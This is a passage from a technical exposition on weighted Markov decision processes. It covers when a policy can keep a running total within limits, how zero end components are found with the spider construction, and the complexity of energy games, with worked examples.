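The proof for a maximum of 0 fails only at step 6. Under the alternating policy, the totals 0 and 1 both recur, and at the smaller total, 0, the policy adds 1. The construction therefore produces the policy that always adds 1. This policy has no negative cycle, as step 5 guarantees, but its mean payoff is +1 instead of 0.

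A policy can need a lot of memory to keep the total bounded, even in an MDP with one state and two actions. If one action adds 3 and the other subtracts 2, a policy can subtract whenever the total is at least 2 and add otherwise. Starting from 0, the total goes through 3, 1, 4 and 2 before it returns to 0. For weights +p and −q with no common factor, the shortest sequence of actions that adds up to 0 has p + q steps, so a policy needs at least p + q memory states. Two ten-digit weights can therefore require billions of memory states.

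To keep the total bounded, a policy never needs to look at more than the current state and the running total. Piribauer and Baier call such a policy weight-based. Suppose some policy keeps the total eventually within [L,U] with positive probability. There are only finitely many pairs of a state and a total within these limits, so we can treat them as the states of a larger MDP. With positive probability, a run settles in an end component of this larger MDP, where every total lies between L and U. A weight-based policy that starts in one of the component's pairs can stay inside it on every run. From any other state of the original end component, a policy can almost surely reach the state in one of these pairs, then treat the total on arrival as its new starting point. So even when the signs differ, either some policy makes almost every run bounded from every starting state, or no policy makes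 a run bounded with positive probability.

### Why opposite signs are not enough

If no action has a random outcome, a policy can keep the total bounded whenever the minimum is negative and the maximum is positive. The end component then has a cycle of positive weight p and a cycle of negative weight −q. Because the end component is strongly connected, some closed route passes through a state of each cycle. Let r be the weight of this route. If r ≥ 0, the policy can follow the route q times and the negative cycle r times, for a total of qr − rq = 0. If r is negative, it can follow the route p times and the positive cycle −r times, which also gives 0. Repeating the combined route forever keeps the total bounded.

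Random outcomes can prevent a policy from keeping the total bounded, because the policy may be unable to choose how much it gains or loses. If the robot could no longer wait, it could still raise its total by charging and lower it by cleaning, but it could not keep the total bounded. If it cleans only finitely often, it eventually charges forever and the total rises without limit. If it cleans infinitely often, it almost surely keeps making trips that lose more units than the distance between any fixed limits, even if it recharges exactly what each trip used.

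Steps 1 to 5 of the proof for a maximum of 0 do not use the maximum, so they still give a necessary condition. If boundedness is possible in an end component, some memoryless policy has no negative cycle on some smaller end component. Using the largest recurring totals instead of the smallest gives a memoryless policy with no positive cycle. The robot that cannot wait shows that these conditions are not sufficient. Always charging has no negative cycle, and always cleaning and searching has no positive one, but no policy that combines them can keep the total within fixed limits.

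### Returning to zero without staying near it

Some end components fail even the necessary condition, although a policy can hold their mean payoff at 0. Suppose that a gambler has to choose between two bets in every round:

- Bet a adds 3 or subtracts 1, with probability 1/2 each.
- Bet b subtracts 3 or adds 1, with probability 1/2 each.

Always choosing *a* gains 1 unit per bet on average, and always choosing *b* loses 1. The gambler can therefore recover from losses with *a* and reduce gains with *b*, for example by choosing *a* when the total is 0 or below and *b* when it is above 0. The total then tends to move back towards 0 from either side. The mean payoff is almost surely 0, and the total returns to exactly 0 infinitely often.

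But no policy keeps this total bounded. Whichever bet the gambler chooses, the total rises by at least 1 with probability 1/2. For any limits L and U, if the next U − L + 1 bets all have the upward outcome, the total rises by more than U − L, so it is outside the limits either before or after these bets. This happens with probability 1/2^(U − L + 1) from any point in any run. It therefore almost surely happens infinitely often, so the total is not even eventually bounded.

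The breaches can be rare. Under the policy that steers towards 0, the total in the long run is exactly 0 after about 9.6% of bets, outside [−10,10] after about 0.3%, and outside [−20,20] after about seven in a million. Each extra unit of height multiplies the frequency by about 0.54, but every height has a positive frequency.

Three policies from this section and the previous one all have mean payoff 0 and return to a total of 0 infinitely often:

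| Policy | Average time between returns to 0 | Total bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate +1 and −1 | 2 steps | yes |
| Choose a at or below 0, and b above 0 | about 10 bets | no |
| Bet 1 unit on a fair coin forever | infinite | no |

Steering towards 0 improves on the fair coin, for which the fraction of time the total spends in any fixed interval tends to 0. It may be good enough for an account that can borrow occasionally, but a battery or tank with hard limits would still fail. If the limits are 20 units apart, 21 upward outcomes in a row are enough to break one of them, so under every policy the average number of bets until the first breach is at most about 44 million.

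## How can zero end components be found?

If the maximal mean payoff of an end component is 0, a policy can keep the total bounded exactly when the end component contains a zero end component. Any memoryless policy might have a zero BSCC, but checking every policy is impractical for all but the smallest models. An MDP with 50 states and two actions in each state has 2^50 memoryless policies, about 10^15. Baier and colleagues solve the problem in polynomial time with an algorithm that tests one optimal policy at a time. After a failed test, the algorithm changes the probabilities slightly so that the same BSCC is no longer optimal.

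### Testing one optimal policy

The first step is to find a policy with the highest mean payoff by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The program has one unknown x(s,a) for each state s and action a, namely the long-run fraction of steps in which the run takes a in s. It maximises the mean payoff, which is the sum of x(s,a) times the weight of a in s, subject to three constraints:

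- No fraction is negative.
- The fractions add up to 1.
- The run leaves each state t as often as it enters it. The sum of x(t,a) over all actions a in t therefore equals the sum of x(s,a) · P(t | s,a) over all s and a, where P(t | s,a) is the probability that a leads from s to t.

The solutions to these constraints form a polytope, and at least one of its corners is optimal. At a corner, the pairs with positive fractions form a BSCC with one action per state. So a solver that returns an optimal corner also gives a BSCC with mean payoff 0.

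The second step is to check whether this BSCC has a cycle with nonzero weight. We give one state height 0 and follow the transitions, adding the weight of each action to get the height of the next state. If a transition leads to a state that already has a different height, two paths to that state have different weights, so some cycle has nonzero weight. If this never happens, the BSCC is a zero BSCC and the search is over.

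A conflict means the BSCC is gambling, because its mean payoff is 0. But there may still be a zero end component elsewhere. For example, the gambler who can rest or bet on a fair coin has a mean payoff of 0 either way, so the linear program may return either policy. If it returns the betting policy, the search has to continue.

Deleting all the actions of the gambling BSCC would be a mistake, because some of them may also belong to a zero end component.

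### Tilting the coin

Baier and colleagues instead pick an action in the gambling BSCC and shift a little probability from one of its next states to another, so that the BSCC's mean payoff becomes negative. For the gambler, we can lower the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.49. Each bet then loses 0.02 units on average. A bet takes two steps, one to toss the coin and one to settle, so the mean payoff of betting is −0.01. Resting still has mean payoff 0, and the linear program now returns resting.

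The change preserves the zero end components because they depend only on the weights and on which transitions are possible. As long as every positive probability stays positive and every zero probability stays zero, the modified MDP has the same end components, cycles and cycle weights as the original.

After each shift, the algorithm solves the linear program again. There are three possible results:

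- The optimal BSCC is a zero BSCC. It is also one in the original MDP.
- The maximal mean payoff is negative. The modified MDP has no zero end component, since staying in one would give a mean payoff of 0, and so the original has none either.
- The optimal BSCC is gambling. The algorithm shifts some probability in this BSCC and repeats.

The direction of the shift matters. If we raised the gambler's chance of winning to 0.51, betting would have a positive mean payoff and the linear program would keep returning it. In a larger MDP, many policies can use the same action, so the shift must not give any of them a positive mean payoff.

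Solving the linear program also yields the corrections h(s) from the previous section, which can be used to change the MDP so that a gambling BSCC with mean payoff 0 gets a negative mean payoff. No action raises the corrected total on average, and the actions of a BSCC with mean payoff 0 leave it unchanged on average. If the BSCC is gambling, at least one of its actions can lead to states with different corrections. Shifting some of this action's probability from a state with a higher correction to one with a lower correction makes the action lower the corrected total on average and does not affect any other action. No policy can then have a positive mean payoff, and every BSCC that contains the action has a negative one.

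The action therefore never again appears in an optimal BSCC with mean payoff 0. Since the same corrections remain valid, each further shift uses a new state-action pair. This is consistent with the bound Baier and colleagues give on the number of rounds, the number of states times the number of actions. For 50 states and two actions, that is at most 100 rounds.

Consider the gambler who cannot rest and has to stake either 1 unit or 5 on a fair coin:

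| Round | Result of the linear program | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always stake 1: gambling | lower the chance of winning this bet to 0.49 |
| 2 | always stake 5: gambling | lower the chance of winning this bet to 0.49 |
| 3 | maximal mean payoff −0.01 | stop: there is no zero end component |

Each of the many policies that switch between the two stakes also has a negative mean payoff after the second shift, so there is no need to test them.

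### Flattening a zero BSCC

The algorithm above stops at the first zero BSCC. This is enough to decide whether a policy can keep the total bounded, but other questions, such as whether the MDP is weight-divergent, depend on what else it contains. If the linear program returns the policy of resting forever, this result does not show that the gambler could also bet and so exceed every upper limit.

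To examine the rest of the MDP, we need to remove the zero BSCC without changing anything else. Simply deleting its actions could block other policies, because a run may have to pass through the BSCC to get from one part of the MDP to another.

Baier and colleagues solve this with what they call the spider construction. It replaces the paths inside a zero BSCC with direct moves to one reference state r. All paths from x to y inside the BSCC have the same weight w(x,y), so the construction can assign the right weight to each direct move:

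1. Delete the action that the BSCC uses in each of its states.
2. Give each state x of the BSCC other than r a new action that always leads to r, with weight w(x,r).
3. Move every other action of x to r. The action keeps its probabilities, and its new weight is w(r,x) plus its old weight.

The result looks like a spider, with r as its body and the new actions as its legs.

Suppose a run enters the BSCC in x and later leaves it from y by an action of weight c. In the original MDP, this changes the total by w(x,y) + c. In the flattened MDP, the run goes from x to r and then takes the moved action, which together change the total by w(x,r) + w(r,y) + c. The two changes are equal because the path from x to y can go through r.

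A policy for the flattened MDP can also be used in the original MDP. When it chooses an action that the construction moved from y to r, the policy in the original MDP follows the BSCC's actions until it reaches y, which happens almost surely, and then takes the chosen action. Only runs that stay in the zero BSCC forever have no counterpart in the flattened MDP, and their totals are bounded.

If the BSCC has k states, flattening it deletes k actions and adds k − 1. Each flattening therefore removes one state-action pair overall, so the process must end. Even after repeated flattening, each new weight is the weight of a path in the original MDP that repeats no state, plus at most one further action. If the original MDP has n states and its weights are at most M in absolute value, the new weights are at most nM in absolute value.

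### Testing for weight-divergence

The spider construction makes it possible to test a strongly connected MDP for weight-divergence as follows:

1. Compute the maximal mean payoff. If it is positive, the answer is yes, because some policy makes the total tend to plus infinity. If it is negative, the answer is no.
2. If it is 0, find an optimal BSCC. If this BSCC is gambling, the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise, it is a zero BSCC. Flatten it. If the reference state has no action left, the answer is no. If it has one, go back to step 1 with all states that the reference state can still reach.

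The states in the last step again form a strongly connected MDP. The flattening can make a state unreachable only if that state belonged to the BSCC, and such a state has a single action, which leads to r.

An example with four states and seven actions shows how the test proceeds:

| State | Action | Weight | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | A | −3 | t |
| s | B | −2 | u or v, with probability 1/2 each |
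| t | C | +3 | s |
| t | D | +2 | s or u, with probability 1/2 each |
| u | E | +2 | s |
| v | F | +2 | s |
| v | G | −1 | t |

With the corrections h(s) = 0, h(t) = 3 and h(u) = h(v) = 2, every action leaves the corrected total unchanged on average. The maximal mean payoff is therefore 0. Many BSCCs are optimal, and the order in which the linear program returns them depends on the solver. One possible order is:

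1. *A and C.* The run alternates between s and t with weights −3 and +3, so this is a zero BSCC. We choose s as the reference state. State t gets a leg to s with weight +3, and action D moves from t to s, with weight −3 + 2 = −1.
2. *B, E and F.* The run goes from s to u or v and back, and both cycles weigh 0. States u and v get legs to s with weight +2, and action G moves from v to s, with weight −2 − 1 = −3.
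3. *G and the leg from t.* The cycle weighs −3 + 3 = 0. Flattening it deletes G and replaces the leg from t with an identical one.
4. *D and the leg from u.* Only D is left in s. It has weight −1 and leads either straight back to s or to u, from which the leg adds 2. Each return to s therefore changes the total by −1 or +1, with equal probability. This BSCC is gambling, so the MDP is weight-divergent.

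The last policy, translated back to the original MDP, takes A in s, D in t and E in u. If the linear program had returned this policy first, the test would have ended in the first round. If D did not exist, s would have no action left after the third round, and the answer would be no.

Reversing the signs of all weights gives a test for negative weight-divergence. Both tests take polynomial time, since each round requires solving one linear program and there are at most as many rounds as state-action pairs.

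### Finding all maximal zero end components

We can also combine the two techniques, still assuming that the maximal mean payoff is 0. Whenever the optimal BSCC is a zero BSCC, we flatten it and record its actions, and if it is gambling, we shift some probability. The search ends when the reference state has no action left or the maximal mean payoff becomes negative.

In the example, the fourth round shifts some of D's probability from u to s. D then loses on average, so the maximal mean payoff is negative and the search ends. The recorded actions are A, B, C, E, F and G. Since overlapping zero end components combine when the maximum is 0, these six actions form a single zero end component on all four states, which is the only maximal one.

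The search finds every action that belongs to a zero end component. As long as such an action remains in the flattened MDP, a zero end component containing it also remains, and the maximal mean payoff is still 0.

The corrections shorten the calculation, because the zero end components are exactly the end components in which no transition changes the corrected total. We can solve one linear program, delete each action with an outcome that changes the corrected total, and compute the maximal end components of what remains. In the example, D changes the corrected total by −1 if it leads to s and by +1 if it leads to u, so we delete D, which leaves the same six actions.

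The spider construction is still useful when a later calculation needs an MDP without zero end components, because it removes them without changing the totals of runs that pass through them.

### How far the total must fall

Even in a zero end component, the total may have to fall before it recovers, and how far it falls can depend on the policy. To measure this, Baier and colleagues define the recurrence value of a state s as the largest K for which some policy, starting in s with a total of 0, returns to s infinitely often and never lets the total fall below K. Since the total starts at 0, the recurrence value is at most 0.

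When the maximal mean payoff is 0, leaving the maximal zero end component cannot improve this value. Suppose that a policy achieves the highest floor K but can return to s with a total of −1. From then on, the total never falls more than |K| − 1 below −1. The same behaviour from the beginning would therefore achieve the floor K + 1, which contradicts the choice of K. A lower total on return leads to the same contradiction, so the total is at least 0 at every return. The corrected total never rises on average, so if the total at s were above 0 on some returns, it would have to be below 0 on others. The total is therefore exactly 0 at every return, which is possible only in a zero end component.

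To compute the recurrence value of s, an algorithm can take the maximal zero end component that contains s and measure all heights from s. It tests a floor by deleting all states below that floor and all actions that might lead to a deleted state, then checking whether s still belongs to an end component. Only the heights of the states need testing, so there are at most as many candidate floors as states.

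In the four-state example, t is 3 units below s, and u and v are 2 units below it. For a floor of −2, we delete t and the actions A and G, which lead to t. Actions B, E and F still form an end component that contains s. For a floor of −1, we must also delete u and v, which leaves no action in s. The recurrence value of s is therefore −2, which a policy achieves by taking B in s and F in v.

Without F, the recurrence value of s would fall to −3. Action B leads to v half the time, and the only way out of v would then be through t. The floor must hold on every possible run, including those where B leads to v rather than u.

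The recurrence value of t is 0 because all other states are higher. A policy in t therefore needs no reserve above its lower limit, but a policy in s needs 2 units.

### Why the search is hard when gains are possible

All these methods require the maximal mean payoff to be 0 or, with the signs reversed, the minimal one to be 0. Baier and colleagues show that deciding whether a zero end component exists is NP-complete without such an assumption, so a proposed solution is easy to check, but no polynomial-time algorithm for finding one is known.

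A proposed zero end component is easy to check with heights. To show that finding one is hard, Baier and colleagues use the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a given target. For the list 3, 5, 6 and the target 8, we can build an MDP with four states in a circle:

| State | Available weights | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 or 0 | 2 |
| 2 | +5 or 0 | 3 |
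| 3 | +6 or 0 | 4 |
| 4 | −8 | 1 |

Each trip round the circle adds some of the numbers and then subtracts the target, 8. A zero end component has to contain the whole circle. It cannot include both actions in the same state, because switching between them would change the weight of a trip. So every trip adds the same numbers, and they must sum to 8. Here, 3 and 5 do, so a zero end component exists.

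The eight possible selections add up to 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. After subtracting the target, the weights of a trip range from −8 to +6, so the mean payoff ranges from −2 to +1.5. The linear program returns the policy that selects all three numbers, which doesn't help find the selection with sum 8. Shifting probabilities cannot help either, because no action has a random outcome. A list of n numbers gives a circle of only n + 1 states but 2^n possible selections.

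If the target is 7 instead, no selection works, so there is no zero end component. But a policy with memory can alternate between selecting only 6 and selecting both 3 and 5. The trips then weigh −1 and +1 in turn, and the total stays bounded. So although zero end components are hard to find in this family of examples, that does not make boundedness hard to decide. With no random outcomes, a negative minimum and a positive maximum are enough for boundedness, as the previous section explained.

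Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are large, because an algorithm can otherwise list all possible sums. Zero end components are hard to find even when the weights are small. Suppose n towns are connected by one-way roads, with each town as a state and each road as an action. The roads out of one chosen town weigh −(n − 1), and all other roads weigh +1. A zero end component contains a cycle that has weight 0 and repeats no town. This cycle has to pass through the chosen town, since all other weights are positive, and it has to include n − 1 other towns to bring the total back to 0. It therefore visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a cycle exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is also NP-complete, although no weight is larger than n − 1 in absolute value.

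### Earlier methods and later uses

The counter of Brázdil and colleagues changes by at most 1 per step, so larger weights require extra states. For example, an action with weight +1,000 becomes a chain of 1,000 steps that add 1 each, with 999 extra states between them. An action with a nine-digit weight needs at least 99,999,999 extra states.

The running time of their algorithm is polynomial in the number of states, including these extra ones. With arbitrary integer weights, it therefore grows with the size of the weights themselves, which makes the algorithm pseudo-polynomial. The running time of the spider-based test grows only with the number of digits in the weights.

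Brázdil and colleagues maximise the probability of exceeding every limit without requiring the MDP to be strongly connected. The spider-based test can give the same result for arbitrary weights if we apply it to each maximal end component and then solve the standard problem of computing the highest probability of reaching a weight-divergent one.

Some earlier work on controlled queues capped the otherwise unbounded counter at a fixed number N and treated higher values as dead ends. Brázdil and colleagues warn that this can radically change the model's behaviour, even without a controller. For example, the running total of fair coin flips never settles, but if the model stops at N, the total almost surely ends there.

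Piribauer and Baier use a slightly modified spider construction in their work on expected totals when some runs never reach the goal. In polynomial time, they transform an MDP without positively weight-divergent end components into one in which every end component has a negative maximal mean payoff. For every policy in either MDP, the other has a policy with the same probability of reaching the goal and the same expected total. The new MDP may contain an extra state called "fail", which a run can never leave. This state can represent the choice of staying in a zero end component forever, which the original spider construction removes.

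A simpler method works if no weight is negative, because every action in a zero end component then has weight 0, so all its states have the same height and can be merged into one. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) do this in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* before looking for policies that balance a high expected total against its variability. They also add a transition of weight 0 to a state where the run ends, to represent staying in the merged end component forever. The spider construction is necessary only when gains and losses cancel inside an end component, because the total then depends on where the run enters and leaves.

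There appears to be no published implementation of the spider construction. *Implementation and Analysis of Approximation Algorithms For One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (Saxena, 2021), an undergraduate project at the University of Edinburgh, implements and analyses several algorithms for one-counter MDPs, but not the spider construction.

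## How is it decided whether given limits can be kept, and with what probability?

The methods so far decide whether some policy can keep the running total bounded, but the limits it achieves may be too wide for a particular battery. Often the capacity is fixed in advance, so the limits L and U are given integers, and we want to know whether a policy can keep the total between them at every step. As before, fixed limits leave only finitely many combinations of state and total to consider.

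### Pairing each state with the total

Pair every state s with every total x from L to U. If |S| is the number of states, this gives |S| · (U − L + 1) pairs. An action of weight w that leads from s to t now leads from the pair (s, x) to the pair (t, x + w), with the same probability, as long as x + w is within the limits. We can then find the safe pairs by deletion:

1. Delete every action that might take the total outside [L,U] or lead to a deleted pair.
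2. Delete every pair that has no action left.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The surviving pairs form the winning region. Each has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region. A policy that always picks such an action stays within the limits forever, on every run. If a pair is removed in round k, no policy starting there can guarantee more than k − 1 steps within the limits.

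The policy depends only on the current state and the total, so it is memoryless on the pairs and needs at most U − L + 1 memory states in the original MDP. The number of pairs can still be a problem. A model with 50 states and limits [0, 100] has 5,050 pairs, which a computer can handle instantly. With an upper limit of 1,000,000 it has about 50 million, and each further digit in the limit multiplies this number by about ten.

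### Adding or subtracting 1 or 2

Suppose a system has one state and two actions. Action a adds 1 or 2 to the total, with probability 1/2 each, and action b subtracts 1 or 2, also with probability 1/2 each. (To attach the weights to actions, as in the definition of an MDP, we could add a state for each outcome, but this would not change the result.)

| Total | a leads to | b leads to | Safe action for [0,3] | Safe action for [0,2] |
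|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | −1 or −2 | a | a |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or −1 | a | none |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 0 | b | b |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 1 | b | (outside the limits) |

For the limits [0,3], every total has a safe action, so no pair is removed. A policy that plays a at 0 or 1 and b at 2 or 3 keeps the total in [0,3] forever.

For the limits [0,2], the first round deletes the total 1, because a might raise it to 3 and b might lower it to −1. The second round removes action a from 0 and action b from 2, because both might lead to 1. No safe actions are left, so no policy can keep the total in [0,2] forever, whatever the starting total.

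A policy can still try to last as long as possible. Let p(n) be the best probability of staying in [0,2] for n rounds from a total of 0. By symmetry, it is the same from 2. Let q(n) be the best probability from 1. From 0, action a leads to 1 or 2. From 1, either action breaks a limit with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to 0 or 2. Therefore

p(n+1) = (p(n) + q(n))/2 and q(n+1) = p(n)/2,

with p(0) = q(0) = 1. If we multiply p(n) by 2^n, we get the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. After ten rounds we reach 144, so the best chance of surviving ten rounds from 0 is 144/1,024, or about 14%. Fibonacci numbers eventually grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step, so in the long run each further round multiplies the chance of survival by 1.618/2, or about 0.81. On average, the breach comes in the sixth round.

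Now suppose that the larger step has a probability of only 1%. The winning regions do not change, because the deletion rule depends only on which outcomes are possible. No policy can keep the total in [0,2] forever, but each further round now multiplies the chance of survival by about 0.995, and the total leaves this range after about 201 rounds on average.

Some limits can be less strict. In a tank that drives a moulding machine, for example, the pressure must never be too low, but excess pressure only wears out the valve. *Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints* (Hélouët, Markey and Raha, 2019) therefore studies soft upper limits, which can be exceeded subject to a restriction on the number of violations, the length of the longest unbroken series of violations, or the sum of the excess amounts. An algorithm can check such a restriction by storing the relevant number alongside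 the state and the total.

In the example, let 2 be a soft upper limit and 3 a hard one. Allowing a finite number of violations is not enough, because once the policy had used them up, it would have to keep the total in [0,2]. But no violation has to last more than one step, since b leads from 3 to 2 or 1, so a rule that forbids only two violations in a row is easy to satisfy.

### Chance as an opponent

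The deletion rule keeps a pair if some action has only safe outcomes. The same rule decides a two-player game in which a controller picks an action and an opponent then picks the next state from those the action can lead to, because the controller needs an action that is safe whichever of them the opponent picks.

In *Infinite Runs in Weighted Timed Automata with Energy Constraints*, Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues define the winning region of such energy games this way. Their example applications include robots that run on solar cells or look for a docking station when their charge is low.

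An MDP becomes such a game if the opponent picks the random outcomes. As we saw in the first section, a policy succeeds almost surely exactly when it wins this game. Chatterjee and Doyen concluded this for a lower limit, but it also holds for two-sided limits.

We can also turn any such game into an MDP by replacing the opponent's choices with random ones that give every possible reply a positive probability. If the replies have different weights, each gets an extra state that carries its weight. Both translations take polynomial time, so an algorithm for the games also works for almost-sure limits in MDPs, and a proof that the games are hard applies to the MDPs too.

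### The cost of large numbers

The number of pairs grows with the limits themselves, but the length of the input grows only with the number of digits in the limits, so the deletion method can take exponential time. Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues proved in 2008 that deciding whether the controller can keep given limits is EXPTIME-complete. This means that the problem can be solved in exponential time and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably need more than polynomial time, so no method can always decide this one in polynomial time. The deletion method is still fast if the limits and the number of states are small.

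The hardness proof uses countdown games, in which two players move through a graph and each move adds a positive number to a counter. One player tries to make the counter hit a given target exactly, and the other tries to prevent this. Two-sided limits are hard to keep because they can require hitting a target exactly.

In the circle of states from the previous section, the policy adds some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 on each trip and then has to subtract 8. Suppose it starts with a total of 0 and has to stay in [0,8]. Just before the subtraction, the total must be at least 8, or it would fall below 0, and it can't be more than 8. So the policy has to select numbers that add up to exactly 8, such as 3 and 5. Bouyer and colleagues use this construction to show that the problem is NP-hard even without an opponent.

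If the policy has to subtract 7 instead, no selection adds up to exactly 7, so it cannot keep the total in [0,7]. It can keep the total in [0,8] forever by alternating as in the previous section, with 3 and 5 on one trip and only 6 on the next.

The winning region can also have gaps. For the circle with target 8 and limits [0,8], the policy can begin a trip safely with a total of 0, 2, 3, 5 or 8, but not with 1, 4, 6 or 7. From 2, for example, it can add 6 and return to 0, but from 1 it would need to add 7. Starting with one more unit can therefore turn success into failure. This cannot happen with only a lower limit, so the smallest sufficient starting total for each state describes the whole winning region.

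Bouyer, Hofman and colleagues report in *Bounding Average-energy Games* (2016) that a winning controller may need memory exponential in the length of the input, and that exponential memory is always enough.

In energy games without an opponent, deciding whether given limits can be kept is PSPACE-complete, but this result applies only to MDPs without random outcomes. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Here, an algorithm can guess a path one move at a time and store only a few pairs, without building the whole set. The 2008 paper had proved only that the problem is in PSPACE and NP-hard. Hélouët and colleagues explain that the proof of PSPACE-hardness uses results about automata with a single bounded counter.

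The problem is much easier if nobody has a choice to make. Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues check in polynomial time whether all runs of a system stay within given limits, using much the same method as described earlier for Markov chains. This check can also be used to determine whether every policy of an MDP stays within the limits.

### More than one total

A system may have to keep several totals within limits at once. Fahrenberg, Juhl and colleagues, in *Energy Games in Multiweighted Automata*, give the example of a robotic lawn mower with a battery that holds 4 units and a grass container that holds 3. Both start empty. The mower has three options:

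- Cutting uses 2 units of charge and adds 1 or 2 units of grass, depending on how tall the grass is.
- Emptying uses 1 unit of charge and removes 1 unit of grass.
- Charging always adds 4 units, so it would damage a battery that is not completely empty.

A safe policy charges when the battery is empty. Otherwise, it cuts if the battery has at least 2 units of charge and the container holds at most 1 unit of grass, and it empties the container if it cannot cut. If the container's capacity is only 2 units, the mower can fail after a single cut. It has to begin by charging and cutting, and if the grass is short, it then has 2 units of charge and 1 unit of grass. Cutting again might overfill the container. Emptying the container leaves 1 unit of charge, which is too little for cutting and too much for charging.

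When there are several totals, the deletion method still works, with each pair now consisting of a state and a list of totals. Having several totals does not put the problem in a harder complexity class, because any such game can be translated in polynomial time into one with a single total. Fahrenberg and colleagues do this by storing each total in its own block of digits within one large number.

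### When the limits are unknown

A designer who has not yet chosen a battery may ask whether any capacity, which sets the upper limit, would be large enough. If one upper limit works for a fixed starting total and lower limit, so does every larger one. Juhl, Guldstrand Larsen and Raskin (2013) showed how to compute all the upper limits that work in games with several totals.

Larsen, Laursen and Zimmermann (2015) show in *Limit Your Consumption! Finding Bounds in Average-energy Games* that whether some upper limit works for a single total can be decided in doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME), where the exponent is itself exponential in the length of the input. Exponential time is enough if the weights are written in unary, as tally marks. The problem is at least as hard as deciding who wins a mean-payoff game. These results also apply to almost-sure limits in MDPs, by the translation between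 opponents and chance.

In the extended version of *Reachability games with relaxed energy constraints* (2021), Hélouët and colleagues remark that deciding whether a limit exists can be harder than testing a given one. Without an opponent, their results suggest the opposite, since the existence problem is in NP while testing given limits is PSPACE-complete. With an opponent, testing is EXPTIME-complete, but their 2EXPTIME result for the existence problem is only an upper bound, so a better algorithm might still remove the difference.

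Larsen and colleagues show that if a controller playing against an opponent can keep the total at 0 or above and its long-run average below some threshold, it can also keep the total below some upper limit. This result does not carry over to MDPs, where chance replaces the opponent. Suppose one action adds 1 and another subtracts 2 or adds 1, with probability 1/2 each. A policy can choose the first action at totals of 0 and 1, and the second from 2 upwards. The total then never falls below 0, and its long-run average is almost surely about 2.6. But both actions can raise the total by 1, so no upper limit holds. If an opponent chose the outcomes instead, it would raise the total every time, and the average would also grow without bound.

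The decision is easier if the designer can choose both limits. Fahrenberg and colleagues show that, without random outcomes, suitable limits exist exactly when the policy can reach a closed route of total weight 0. The route may visit a state more than once, and an algorithm can check for such a route in polynomial time.

When outcomes are random, we can again replace chance with an opponent. If no limits work, the opponent can defeat every policy with one fixed reply to each state and action. These replies turn the MDP into an ordinary graph, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time that no reachable closed route in this graph has weight 0. The problem is therefore in coNP, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a proof checkable in polynomial time.

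In the example with steps of 1 or 2, the opponent has no fixed replies that defeat the policy. For example, if the opponent always adds 2 after action a and subtracts 1 after action b, the policy can play a once and b twice, for a total of 0. Against the robot that can charge or clean but cannot wait, the opponent can make every search fail. The robot can then charge forever or, once it has left the dock, search forever, but no closed route has weight 0.

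This test also covers end components whose minimal mean payoff is negative and whose maximal mean payoff is positive. The signs alone do not determine whether a policy can keep the total bounded in such a component. A policy can do so exactly when, from at least one state, some policy can keep the total within some fixed limits at every step.

| Given | With random outcomes, almost surely | Without random outcomes |
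|---|---|---|
| L and U | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| L, but not U | in 2EXPTIME | in NP |
| Neither L nor U | in coNP | polynomial time |

These results assume that the weights do not depend on the unknown capacity. The mower's charger violates this assumption because it always adds a full battery's worth of charge. Fahrenberg and colleagues prove that without this assumption the existence problem is undecidable, even with only two totals and no opponent, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases.

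### The best probability of staying within the limits

If a run starts outside the winning region, every policy has a positive probability of breaking the limits, but some policies may reach the winning region first. The highest probability of staying within the limits forever equals the highest probability of reaching the winning region without breaking them. This is because a run that never breaks the limits almost surely settles in an end component of pairs, and the deletion rule never removes such an end component.

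A linear program can compute this probability. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, give the standard version, which has one unknown for each state. Here, each unknown is the best probability of success from a pair:

- For a pair in the winning region, it is 1.
- For a pair that cannot reach the winning region, it is 0. A breach also counts as 0.
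- For every other pair, it is at least the average over the next pairs, weighted by their probabilities, for each available action.

The program minimises the sum of the unknowns because larger numbers can also satisfy the constraints. For example, setting every unknown in the last group to 1 would satisfy them.

To see how this works, take the limits [0,2] again and add an action that tries to shut the system down. An attempt uses 2 units and succeeds with probability 1/2. After a successful attempt, the total never changes again. The winning region consists only of the pairs in which the system is off. While it is still running, the unknowns x(0), x(1) and x(2) have to satisfy the following constraints:

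| Total | Action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | x(0) ≥ (x(1) + x(2))/2 |
| 1 | a | x(1) ≥ x(2)/2 |
| 1 | b | x(1) ≥ x(0)/2 |
| 2 | b | x(2) ≥ (x(0) + x(1))/2 |
| 2 | shut down | x(2) ≥ (1 + x(0))/2 |

The smallest solution is x(0) = 0.6, x(1) = 0.4 and x(2) = 0.8. The best policy plays a at totals of 0 and 1 and tries to shut down at 2. Starting from 0, it stays within the limits forever with probability 60%. At 1, both a and b break a limit half the time, but a is better because the other half of the time it leads to 2, where the policy can try to shut down.

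A linear program can be solved in time polynomial in its size, so the whole calculation takes time polynomial in the number of pairs and at most exponential in the length of the input. Deciding whether a policy can reach a given probability includes the almost-sure problem as a special case, so it is also EXPTIME-complete.

### The odds of staying on budget

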